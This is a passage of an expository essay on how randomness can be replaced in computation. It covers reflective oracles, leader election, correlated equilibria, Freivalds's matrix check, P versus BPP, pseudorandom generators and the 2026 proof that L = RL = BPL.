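Suppose M asks a reflective oracle whether M will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answers yes, M always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, M always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability r, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is above one half, the answer should always be no, and if r is below one half, it should always be yes. Only r = 1/2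 is consistent. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin. If M asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

One oracle has to be consistent about every program at once. To prove that this is possible, start with a list of guesses that gives each question a probability of yes and each program a probability of outputting 1. Then correct the list:

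- A question's new probability of yes is 1 if the program's guessed probability is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.
- A program's new probability comes from following it for one step. If the step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, the new probability is the weighted average over the possible results.

A list that is one of its own allowed corrections describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem requires that, for any list, everything between two allowed corrections is also an allowed correction. An oracle that could only answer a definite yes or no would fail this condition at the threshold, where both answers would be allowed but nothing in between. For the contrary program M, the corrected r is 1 when r is below one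 half and 0 when it is above, so r can equal its correction only at one half, and only if the values between 0 and 1 are allowed there.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. If their outcomes have utilities u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1, it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

asks whether this is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. In matching pennies, the matcher is then asking whether his opponent is more likely to play heads than tails. The oracle's answers to the two players are consistent only if each plays heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only his own strategy. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it.

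The randomness here comes from the oracle. Apart from its query to the oracle, the agent's decision rule is deterministic, and when the oracle answers at random, the agent is indifferent between its actions. The oracle's probabilities are determined by the requirement that its answers about all the programs be consistent with each other. In the previous section's penalty kick, the oracle would send the kicker left with probability 0.375 because that keeps the keeper indifferent. Fixing the oracle's seed would make its answers about M definite, and therefore wrong.

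Wyeth and colleagues show that an ordinary computer can approximate the probabilities of some reflective oracle ever more closely, though it can never determine how close its estimates are. They use such oracles to model Bayesian players who must each treat the others' actual strategies as possible. In a known repeated game, these players approach a Nash equilibrium, even though Bayesian reasoning doesn't require them to randomize. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar oracle for agents whose model of the universe includes themselves.

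### Identical copies

Suppose two identical robots must go to different charging stations, A and B, without communicating. If they are deterministic and have the same inputs, they always choose the same station and always fail. If each tosses a private coin and chooses A with probability p, they succeed with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is at most one half. The man in Damascus has the same formula because he also has to differ from something with the same probabilities as himself. With ten stations, two robots that choose uniformly succeed 90% of the time. Three robots that need three different stations succeed only 2/9 of the time.

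The robots don't need coins if they have different names. If they are numbered 1 and 2, the rule "1 goes to A and 2 goes to B" always works. They can also use their positions. For example, the robot further to the left can go to A, as long as both agree on which way is left.

Computer scientists study the same problem as leader election, in which exactly one processor in a network must declare itself the leader. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that identical deterministic processors in a ring can't do this. *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives a short proof. The processors all start in the same state, so they send and receive the same messages and move to the same next state. This repeats at every step, so if one declares itself leader, they all do.

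With private coins, the processors can elect a leader. *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, by Itai and Rodeh, describes an algorithm in which each processor is given the size of the ring. In each round, if *a* processors are still competing, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Each candidate sends a token around the ring, so every processor can count the candidates. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they compete in the next round, and if there are none, the same *a* processors compete again. With two processors, each round has a one-half chance of producing a leader, so the election takes two rounds on average. For a large ring, the average is only about 2.44.

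Coin tosses can't guarantee a leader by any fixed deadline. If they could, the processors would also succeed when all their coins happened to land the same way, which would contradict Angluin's proof. With two processors, the chance of having no leader after ten rounds is 1/1,024. If the processors aren't given the size of the ring, they may also make mistakes. In a ring twice as large as they assume, both halves could happen to get the same tosses and each elect a leader.

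If the processors have unique numbers, each can send its number around the ring and pass on only numbers larger than its own. The processor whose number comes back to it becomes the leader. This takes as many steps as there are processors and needs no randomness.

The random algorithm's seeds can be fixed, but they must differ between processors. Processors with the same fixed seed are identical again, like the programs in the previous section that all started their random number generators from one seed. Different fixed seeds work as names, but somebody has to assign them, whereas private coins let identical processors create their own names as they run.

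### Shared coins

Identical copies that must act differently need private coins, but a team that must act together may need a shared one. The two robots that had to choose the same door could agree on one beforehand, but an opponent who knows their method and can block one door would block that one. If each robot flips its own fair coin, they choose the same door half the time, and that door is open half the time, so they succeed 25% of the time. If they share a fair coin that the opponent can't see, they always choose the same door and succeed 50% of the time.

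Without an opponent, a team with a common reward and unlimited memory gains nothing from a shared coin, because the averaging argument applies to the team as a whole. A team with limited memory can gain from one. Suppose the two identical-looking states of Singh and colleagues involve two agents, who must both choose B in state 1a and both choose A in state 1b. The team earns R and moves to the other state if both are right, and otherwise loses R and stays where it is. Agents without memory who always repeat the same actions soon lose R every time. With the best private coins, both are right a quarter of the time, for an average reward of −R/2. With a shared fair coin, both are right half the time, for an average of 0.

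*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* calls such a shared source of randomness a correlation device. As in the original problem, alternating is better than any coin. Alternating takes one bit of memory per agent, and both agents must start with the same action.

Shared randomness can also help agents with different interests. Two ferry captains approach a narrow channel from opposite ends, and each can slow down or keep his speed:

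| | Second captain slows down | Second captain keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| First captain slows down | 6 each | 2 for the first, 7 for the second |
| First captain keeps speed | 7 for the first, 2 for the second | 0 each |

If the captains randomize independently, in equilibrium each slows down with probability 2/3 and averages 4.67. Suppose instead a harbourmaster picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, with equal probability, and privately tells each captain only his own action. A captain told to keep his speed knows that the other will slow down, so he gets 7 by obeying and 6 by slowing down. A captain told to slow down thinks the other is equally likely to slow down or keep his speed, so he expects 4 by obeying and 3.5 by keeping his speed. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5.

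The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Reflective oracles don't produce this kind of coordination, because they make a separate random draw for every question, even when two agents ask the same one.

If the captains meet every day, the harbourmaster could replace his draws with a fixed list, but he would have to keep it secret. If he repeated the three outcomes in a known order, each captain would know when both were supposed to slow down, and would keep his speed to get 7 instead of 6. A simpler public rule gives the first captain priority on odd dates and the second on even ones. It requires no random draws or secrecy, and neither captain gains by breaking it, but each averages only 4.5.

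## Replacing coins when computing time is limited

The robots and the ferry captains used coins to coordinate with others. A program that works alone on a question with one right answer may use coins to finish sooner.

### Checking a multiplication

One way to check whether AB = C for three n × n matrices is to multiply A by B, which takes n³ multiplications by the standard method, or a billion for n = 1,000. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed a faster check, which draws a list r of n random bits, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, so the three products take about three million for n = 1,000.

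For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) but Cr is (41, 94), so the check detects the error.

The check catches any error at least half the time. Let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry in row i and column j. Whatever the other random bits are, switching the j-th bit from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by that nonzero amount, so at most one of the two settings can make the entry zero. Twenty independent rounds miss an error less than once in a million times and take 60 million multiplications. According to Computational Complexity's blog post *Open No More* (2026), the fastest known way to multiply matrices, which OpenAI published in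 October 2026, takes about n^2.25 steps. That still grows faster than n².

A deterministic program can use the list r = (1, x, x², …, xⁿ⁻¹) instead. Each entry of Dr is then a polynomial in x whose coefficients are one row of D. A nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't equal zero when x is a whole number larger than the absolute value of every coefficient, so one round catches every error. If A and B contain single digits and n = 1,000, no entry of AB exceeds 81,000, and x = 100,000 is large enough. But the last entry of r is then a 1 followed by 4,995 zeros, and arithmetic with numbers that long brings the work back to the order of n³.

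### P and BPP

Computer scientists call a program efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, the length of the input in bits. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient deterministic program can solve. BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient program that can toss coins answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. As in Aaronson's string problem, the probability is only over the program's own coin tosses.

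Every problem in P is also in BPP. As of December 2026, it is still unknown whether the two classes are equal, although OpenAI's October release settled the corresponding question for memory (L = RL = BPL). A project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, mentions problems that randomized programs solve in linear time while the best known deterministic programs take exponential time.

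Most researchers nevertheless expect P = BPP. Proving that P and BPP differ would be very hard, because it would also prove that P and NP differ. This follows because BPP lies inside the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes that collapses to P if P = NP. *Yet Another Proof that $BPP \subseteq PH$* (Volkovich, 2026) gives a simplified proof that BPP lies inside the hierarchy. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called P versus NP the biggest open problem in all of mathematics.

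### One seed for every input

The averaging argument gives a fixed seed that does well on average over inputs. By Leonard Adleman's 1978 theorem, there is also a fixed seed that gives the right answer on every input of a given length.

To make errors rare, the proof runs the program 13n times with fresh coins and takes the majority answer. By a standard bound, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−13n/18), which is less than 2⁻ⁿ. The proof then treats the coins for all 13n runs as one long seed. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, and a random seed fails on each with probability below 2⁻ⁿ, so the average number of inputs on which a seed fails is below 1. Since the number of failures is always a whole number, some seed must have none.

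Complexity theorists call such a seed an advice string. A famous example comes from primality testing, where a standard test tries numbers called bases, usually chosen at random, to see whether any of them shows that the tested number is composite. For every number below 2⁶⁴, the twelve primes from 2 to 37 are enough, so a program can store that list and never toss a coin. Establishing this took long computer searches, and the list isn't guaranteed to work for larger numbers. More generally, Adleman's theorem shows that a good seed exists for each input length, but finding one by brute force means testing a huge number of seeds on all 2ⁿ inputs of length n. Proving P = BPP requires a program that works without being given the seed.

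### Turning hardness into randomness

Suppose a BPP program uses m random bits. Trying all 2ᵐ possible strings would take too long, but suppose a generator could stretch a seed of 3 log₂ m bits into m bits, and that using its output instead of random bits changed the program's chance of outputting yes by less than 1/10. A deterministic program could then try all m³ seeds and take the majority answer, which would be right because the right answer would still come up for more than 2/3 − 1/10 ≈ 57% of the seeds. With m = 1,000, the seed has 30 bits, so about a billion runs would replace 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

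Doron, Zuckerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms* that this method's running time depends on how long the generator takes and how long its seed is. Each extra bit in the seed doubles the number of runs. Unlike a player's generator in repeated matching pennies, this generator can take longer than the program whose coins it replaces, because that program isn't designed to crack it. The usual approach to proving P = BPP therefore doesn't need one-way functions.

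In 1994 Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson showed how to build such a generator from a function that is hard for circuits to compute. A circuit is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates that handles inputs of one length. Since each length can have its own circuit, circuits can compute anything that efficient programs with Adleman's advice strings can compute.

Let f be a yes-or-no function that no small circuit can guess noticeably better than a coin toss. If s is a random string, then s followed by f(s) looks random to small circuits and is one bit longer than s. To get many more bits, Nisan and Wigderson apply f to overlapping selections from a single seed. For example, a 25-bit seed can be written in a 5 × 5 square. A formula y = ax² + bx + c, keeping only remainders after division by 5, selects the bit at height y in each column x. There are 125 such formulas, so applying f to the five bits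 each one selects turns the 25 bits into 125. Two different formulas agree in at most two columns, so any two selections share at most two bits.

Suppose a small circuit could tell these 125 bits from random ones. Andrew Yao proved that a circuit of similar size could then guess some output bit from the ones before it, with an advantage at most 125 times smaller. Suppose this is the 80th bit, which is f applied to the 80th selection. By the averaging argument, we can fix the other 20 bits of the seed at the values that suit the guessing circuit best. Each of the 79 earlier output bits then depends on at most two bits that are still free, so a four-entry table can compute it. The guessing circuit and the 79 tables make a small circuit that guesses f, which contradicts the choice of f. Both Yao's step and this reconstruction of f ordinarily use randomness, and Li, Pyne and Tell (2024) study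 what would follow from derandomizing them.

Nisan and Wigderson needed a function that is hard to guess on average. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed that worst-case hardness is enough, so the function only has to be one that every small circuit gets wrong on at least one input. One part of their method is a new function that tells whether the original function answers yes on an odd or even number of several inputs. Someone who has an independent 90% chance of being right about each input gets this right for 20 inputs only 50.6% of the time. Impagliazzo and Wigderson generate these inputs from a short seed, which keeps the new function's own input short.

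Their theorem concerns functions that a program can compute in time 2^(cn) for some constant c. If one of them needs circuits of size at least 2^(δn), for some δ above 0 and every large n, then P = BPP. The generator applies this function to strings of length proportional to log m, so computing it by brute force takes only polynomial time. Weaker hardness requires longer seeds and gives slower deterministic programs:

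| Size of circuits that the function needs | Deterministic time that is enough for any problem in BPP |
|---|---|
| More than any polynomial | 2^(n^ε), for every ε above 0 |
| At least 2^(n^δ) | 2^((log n)^k), for some k |
| At least 2^(δn) | Polynomial |

Almost every function meets the bound in the last row, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n bits and far fewer small circuits. But a function picked at random has no short program, and nobody has proved the bound for a function that a program can compute in time 2^(cn).

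### How much hardness is necessary

*In a World of P=BPP* shows that proving BPP = P essentially requires constructing suitable pseudorandom generators, so a proof that avoids them seems unlikely. Hardness for circuits may be a stronger assumption than necessary, however, and in the 2020s theorists looked for a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

In 2021 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell used a function that is hard for ordinary random programs rather than for circuits. They assume that circuits of polynomial size and limited depth can compute some function f with many output bits, but that any random program with a certain smaller time limit can compute f on only finitely many inputs. On input x, the deterministic program computes f(x) and makes its pseudorandom bits from the result. If these bits failed to fool the original program on x, a random program could use that failure to compute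 f(x) within the smaller time limit. The generator only has to work for the input at hand, whereas Nisan and Wigderson's has to work for all inputs at once.

Chen and Tell also proved a near-converse. If derandomization is possible, then a function of this kind exists, though perhaps without the limit on depth. In 2023, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass closed this gap by proving that derandomization is possible exactly when there are functions that stay hard even for someone who gets a hint of about √n bits about f(x).

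These results are about prBPP, a slightly larger class in which the program has to work only on inputs promised to be clear cases. For example, the program might be given a circuit that outputs 1 on either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3 of its inputs, and have to determine which. In February 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues described how prBPP compares with its deterministic counterpart as the central question in derandomization, in *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning*.

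### Matching in parallel

Several well-known algorithms stopped needing coins in 2026, without any of these assumptions. One of them solves bipartite matching, the task of giving each of n workers one of n jobs, based on a list of who can do what. Deterministic programs have long done this in polynomial time, but coins helped when many processors worked in parallel. The class NC contains the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a power of log n. For a million workers, (log₂ n)² is about 400, while the best deterministic method that improves a matching step by step takes time of order n^(2/3), or 10,000.

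László Lovász's test of 1979 uses a matrix with a row for each worker and a column for each job. It has a separate variable wherever the worker can do the job, and 0 elsewhere. The determinant has one term for each way of giving everyone a job, so it is zero for all values of the variables exactly when there is no such way. With two workers who can both do both jobs, the determinant is

x₁₁x₂₂ − x₁₂x₂₁.

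Setting every variable to 1 gives 1 − 1 = 0, because the two solutions cancel. Random numbers make such cancellation unlikely, and parallel computers do the matrix arithmetic quickly.

This test shows only whether a matching exists. In 1987, Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani showed how to find one by giving each worker-job pair a random weight. With high probability, only one matching then has the lowest total weight, so all the processors work towards the same one. The coins break a tie between equally good options, as they do in the leader election.

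In *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (June 2026), Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues removed the coins from both steps. They add some columns to Lovász's matrix and replace each variable with a Vandermonde matrix, a block of successive powers of chosen numbers. The enlarged matrix has full row rank exactly when everyone can have a job. The powers serve the same purpose as the list 1, x, x² in the matrix check, but here the extra arithmetic is small enough for polynomially many processors. A weighted version of the test gives the maximum weight of any matching, and a method developed earlier by Fenner, Gurjar and Thierauf uses such weights to find the matching itself.

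Earlier deterministic methods were as fast but needed quasi-polynomially many processors, a number that grows roughly like n^(log n). According to Goldreich, in *Bipartite Matching is in NC*, the new result covers only bipartite graphs, so it doesn't apply if any two people may form a pair.

A closely related problem has been harder to derandomize. If some of the worker-job pairs are red, a randomized program can find a matching with exactly k red pairs in polynomial time. In March 2026, *On the Complexity of the Odd-Red Bipartite Perfect Matching Polytope* called it a major open question whether a deterministic program can do this in polynomial time, even if it doesn't have to run in parallel.

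### Spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects n towns, given the prices of m possible cables. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a random method whose average time is proportional to m. It tosses a coin for each cable and finds the cheapest network using only the cables whose coins land heads. If a cable forms a loop with this network and is the most expensive one on that loop, it can't be part of the final answer and is discarded. On average, at most 2n cables remain, however many there were at the start.

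The best deterministic bound for minimum spanning tree was m × α, where α is a function that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 in practice. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says that closing the tiny gap between this bound and linear time had been a huge open problem for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song closed it in November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, with a proof whose main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

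They proved that a number of price comparisons proportional to m is always enough. In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran had published a deterministic algorithm that takes time proportional to the smallest possible number of comparisons, although they didn't know what that number was. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) notes that linear running time therefore follows from the new bound. It also shows that for large m, the worst case needs between 1.641m and 5.824m comparisons. Engineers gain little from the result because α was already at most 4, but it means that coins never reduced the running time on this problem by more than a constant factor.

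### Primes and polynomials

Finding square roots modulo a prime shows how a program uses randomness to factor polynomials. The equation x² = 3 modulo 13, in which only remainders after division by 13 count, has the solutions 4 and 9. A standard random method adds the same random number r to both solutions, without yet knowing them, and succeeds if exactly one of the two sums is a square modulo 13. With r = 0, the sums are 4 and 9, both squares, so the method fails. With r = 1, the sums are 5 and 10, and only 10 is a square, so a short calculation can then separate the two solutions. About half of all values of r work, but it is difficult to name a short list that always contains one of them.

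In November 2025, *Deterministic list decoding of Reed-Solomon codes* (2025) described efficient deterministic factoring over finite fields as an open problem even for polynomials of degree 2, such as this one. Altman (2025), in *Deterministic polynomial factorisation modulo many primes*, avoided the difficulty by factoring one polynomial modulo every prime up to some limit, which keeps the average time per prime low even if factoring is slow for a few of them. OpenAI's October 2026 release then addressed the problem directly, with a result that the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as "Deterministic polynomial factorization over prime fields".

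A month later, the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis gave a second way to handle degree 2. It also removed the last assumption from a primality test that Gary Miller published in 1976. To test 25, this method cubes a base and squares the result twice, keeping remainders after division by 25. The number passes if the cube is 1 or if any of the three results is 24. Base 2 gives 8, 14 and 21, so 25 fails and must be composite. Base 7 gives 18 and then 24, so 25 passes. Primes pass with every base, while an odd composite passes with at most a quarter of them. Forty random bases therefore make the chance of error less than one in 10²⁴.

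Miller avoided random bases by assuming the hypothesis. The bases for which the test fails to detect a composite number N all belong to a restricted family, and the hypothesis implies that some number no larger than 2(ln N)² lies outside it. Trying every base up to that limit is therefore certain to show that N is composite. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge obtained the proof from Anthropic's models on 20 November, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code. The same bound guarantees a small number that is not a square modulo a prime p, and a fast deterministic method for finding square roots modulo p needs only such a number.

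Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena had already shown in 2002 that primality is in P, with a deterministic test that relies on no unproved assumptions. With fast arithmetic, the time for Miller's test grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of digits, compared with the sixth power for the best proven version of their test. Using random bases still takes far less computation. For a 2,048-bit number, Miller's test checks up to about four million bases, 100,000 times as many as the forty random ones.

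Factoring whole numbers is harder than recognizing primes. Until October 2026, the best proven deterministic method took about N^(1/5) steps to factor a number N, or 2⁴¹⁰ steps for a 2,048-bit number. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) reduced the exponent below any fixed positive number. In November a Google system lowered the bound further, to L[1/3], according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026). The previous record for a proven method was L[1/2], set in 1992 by a method that used coins. These results don't bear on whether P = BPP, because nobody has an efficient random program for factoring whole numbers either.

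### Identity testing after VP ≠ VNP

Freivalds's check and Lovász's test are cases of polynomial identity testing, the problem of deciding whether a polynomial is zero everywhere. The polynomial is given as an algebraic circuit, which builds it from variables and constants by adding and multiplying. Multiplying everything out can take too long, since (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₁₀₀ + y₁₀₀) has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The random test instead evaluates the circuit at one random point. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of degree d evaluates to zero with probability at most d/s if each variable takes one of s values at random. Freivalds's check has d = 1 and s = 2, which gives his bound of one half.

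In 2004 Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo adapted the Nisan–Wigderson generator to this problem. They use a polynomial, such as the permanent, that is hard for algebraic circuits to compute. The permanent is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. Evaluating the hard polynomial on overlapping selections from a few numbers produces a list of test points. Any small circuit that is zero at all of these points must be zero everywhere, because a circuit that was zero at all of them but not everywhere could be turned into a small circuit for the hard polynomial.

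Their method relied on the assumption that the permanent is hard to compute. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof, published in November 2026, that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c. This exceeds every polynomial, so identity testing for circuits of polynomial size and degree now has a deterministic algorithm that takes at most 2^(n^ε) steps, for every ε above 0. That is still far slower than the random test. An exponential lower bound would reduce the time to quasi-polynomial, and current knowledge does not rule one out, since the best known circuits for the permanent have size about 2ⁿ.

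Kabanets and Impagliazzo also proved a result in the other direction, which for twenty years suggested that derandomization would be hard. If identity testing has an efficient deterministic algorithm, then either the permanent has no small algebraic circuits or some problem in NEXP, an exponential-time relative of NP, has no small Boolean circuits. The first alternative has now been proved, so an efficient identity test would no longer imply a new lower bound by this route. Derandomizing all of prBPP would still imply the lower bound for NEXP. That bound doesn't follow from VP ≠ VNP, because Boolean circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones.

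### The exponential time hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a different hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, each involving three variables, takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c above 0. OpenAI's algorithm takes only 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

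Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem doesn't assume this hypothesis, but the refutation rules out some candidates for their hard function. The new method also speeds up the deterministic simulation of nondeterministic machines. Any problem whose yes answers have proofs that a standard machine can check in time proportional to n now has programs, and therefore circuits, of size less than 2^(δn) for every δ above 0 and large enough n. So none of these problems can be the hard function. But the theorem needs only one hard function computable in time 2^(cn), and many functions computable in that time have no such proofs.

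The refutation made some people less sure of their intuitions about hardness. In response, Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

### Answers and choices

Even if P = BPP were proved, the penalty taker would still need his coin. Trying every short seed and taking the majority result is a good way to compute an answer, such as the probability of 0.375 with which he should shoot left. If he used the same method to choose the shot itself, most seeds would produce "right", so he would shoot right every time, and a keeper who had done the same calculation could predict it.

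Identical robots that need different charging stations would have the same trouble. CORDIS similarly distinguishes cryptography, which provably requires randomness, from computations with limited time or memory, where the need for it is less clear.

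## Replacing coins when memory or communication is limited

Nobody yet knows whether coins can save a program more than a polynomial amount of time, but it is now known that they save at most a constant factor of memory if the program can reread its input.

### Logarithmic memory

L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with memory proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input in bits. The program can read any part of the input repeatedly but can't write on it, and the input doesn't count towards the memory. The memory can hold a few counters and a few positions in the input. If the input has a million bits, each position takes 20 bits to store.

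BPL is the corresponding class for programs that toss coins and are right with probability at least 2/3 on every input. RL allows errors only when the right answer is yes, and even then the program must answer yes at least half the time. In both classes, the program must finish in polynomial time however the coins land. It can read each toss only once, so it must store any toss it will use again. Hoza's *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* explains the conjecture L = BPL as the claim that a constant factor more memory is always enough to replace the coins in such programs.

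Coins seemed useful because they could save memory. Suppose a program must find out whether any route connects a maze's entrance to its exit. It could mark every junction it visits, but in a maze with 1,000 junctions that takes 1,000 bits. In 1979 Romas Aleliunas and four colleagues showed that the program can instead wander at random, storing only its current junction and a count of its steps. If the maze has 1,500 corridors and a route exists, the walk reaches the exit within about 3 million steps on average, so a walk of 6 million steps misses it at most half the time. Storing the junction and the step count takes 33 bits.

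In 2005 Omer Reingold solved this problem without coins. His program treats the maze as if it had been rebuilt so that every junction has the same small number of exits and any two connected junctions are about log n steps apart. A route through the rebuilt maze is then a list of about log n small choices, and the program has enough memory to try every list in order. It never stores the rebuilt maze, because it can work out any of its corridors from the original maze when needed.

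### Recycling coins

Reingold's method works for mazes but not for every problem in BPL. The general approach began with a pseudorandom generator that Noam Nisan published in the early 1990s. Generators for time-limited programs rely on the unproved assumption that some function is hard for circuits. Nisan's doesn't need this assumption because it exploits the program's small memory.

Halfway through a run, a limited memory can hold very little information about the coins from the first half, so a scrambled copy of those coins can replace fresh ones in the second half. The generator starts with one random block of bits, x, and a list of random hash functions, which are rules for scrambling a block. With one function it outputs x and h₁(x). With two, it outputs x, h₁(x), h₂(x) and h₁(h₂(x)). Each additional function doubles the output, so 16 functions produce 65,536 blocks. The block and each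 function take a number of bits proportional to log n, and the number of functions is also proportional to log n, so the whole seed has about (log n)² bits.

A deterministic program can try every seed, but it needs (log n)² bits to store the current seed and takes far more than polynomial time. Nisan later reduced the time to polynomial with the same memory, as Cheng and Wu (2026) recount in *SC Derandomization for Regular ROBPs and Models Beyond BPL*. His improved program picks the hash functions one at a time and tests each on the given input.

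Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou reduced the memory further in the 1990s. *BPL ⊆ L-AC1* describes the task as estimating powers of a matrix A, which has a row and a column for every setting of the machine's memory. Each entry is the probability of moving from one setting to another in one step, so A⁶⁵⁵³⁶ gives the probabilities after 65,536 steps. Because 65,536 is 16⁴, taking a 16th power four times gives this matrix. Each 16th power needs only four hash functions, and Saks and Zhou use the same four every time. Reusing them would normally be unsafe, because the matrix entering the second round depends on the functions used in the first. Saks and Zhou therefore shift the entries by a small random amount and then round them, which removes nearly all trace of the functions. If a block takes 16 bits, the four functions take 64 bits and storing a place in each of the four rounds takes another 64,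 while Nisan's 16 functions take 256.

The table leaves out constant factors, so only the trend matters.

| Result | Memory for any problem in BPL | With log n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Borodin, Cook and Pippenger, 1983 | (log n)² | 256 |
| Saks and Zhou, 1999 | (log n)^(3/2) | 64 |
| Hoza, 2021 | (log n)^(3/2) / √(log log n) | 32 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | log n | 16 |

### The proof that L = RL = BPL

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, gives a short account of OpenAI's proof, which was part of its October release. The proof begins with the machine's configurations. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine: its control state, the positions of its reading heads and the contents of its memory. With memory proportional to log n, there are only polynomially many of them. Let S(u, v) be the probability of moving from configuration u to configuration v in one step, and let e(u) be the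 probability of accepting in that step. The probability p(u) of ever accepting from u then satisfies p = e + Sp, so

p = (I − S)⁻¹ e = e + Se + S²e + …,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends because the machine always halts. The program has to estimate p for the starting configuration closely enough to tell 2/3 from 1/3.

For example, suppose the start leads to configurations A and B with equal probability. From A, the machine accepts half the time and otherwise moves to B. From B, it accepts half the time and otherwise rejects. Then p(B) = 1/2, p(A) = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and p(start) = 5/8.

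The obvious method for a long run is repeated squaring, which combines steps into pairs, pairs into fours and so on. A program with so little memory can't store the matrices, so it has to recompute every entry from the level below. It has about log n levels in progress at once and uses about log n bits for each, which again comes to (log n)² bits.

OpenAI's proof replaces squaring with a series of stages that change the matrix but not the answer. Let C be the matrix at the beginning of a stage and r the list of immediate acceptance probabilities, so that (I − C)p = r. Multiplying both sides by I + E, for any correction matrix E, gives

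(I − D)p = (I + E)r, where I − D = (I + E)(I − C).

The same p solves the new equation, in which D has replaced C. Choosing E = C would make D equal to C², which is squaring again, but the proof uses more selective corrections. In the example, suppose E's only nonzero entry is 1/2, for the move from the start to A. The machine now skips A. From the start, it accepts at once with probability 1/4 and moves to B with probability 3/4. The total acceptance probability is still 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, but a probability of 1/4 has shifted from moving to another state to accepting at once.

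The correction also left one large entry, the 3/4 for moving to B. To reduce it, a copying step splits B into two identical configurations, and the machine enters each with probability 3/8. Since both copies accept half the time, the answer stays the same. The proof also weakens corrections that would send too much probability to one configuration.

Each stage divides the largest entry by 2^H, for a constant H, and at most doubles the number of active configurations. Suppose H = 3 and the machine has a million configurations. After 20 stages there are at most about 10¹² configurations, and no entry exceeds 8⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. The total probability of moving on from any configuration is at most about one in a million. The probability of accepting immediately from the start is therefore within about a millionth of the answer.

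The program recomputes entries of these matrices as it needs them instead of storing the matrices, and it uses a single seed of order log n bits for all the stages. Xie attributes the (log n)^(3/2) bits that earlier methods needed to their list of separate seeds. To compare two items, the program temporarily uses memory that already holds other data, then restores the contents.

OpenAI also published a version in the proof-checking language Lean. It covers the statements L = RL and RL = BPL for Turing machines with several tapes that toss fresh coins at each step and halt in polynomial time on every sequence of tosses. It leaves out the numerical bounds and the explicit procedure for converting a random program. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains why such theorems are hard to formalize. Even the obvious fact that a machine can combine two strings bit by bit in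 polynomial time needs a long formal proof.

The manuscript has about 400 kilobytes of text. It uses a chain of eight constants that each have to be "sufficiently large", so the constant factor in front of log n may be enormous. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow hopes that people, perhaps working with AI, will write simpler versions of the most important proofs in the release.

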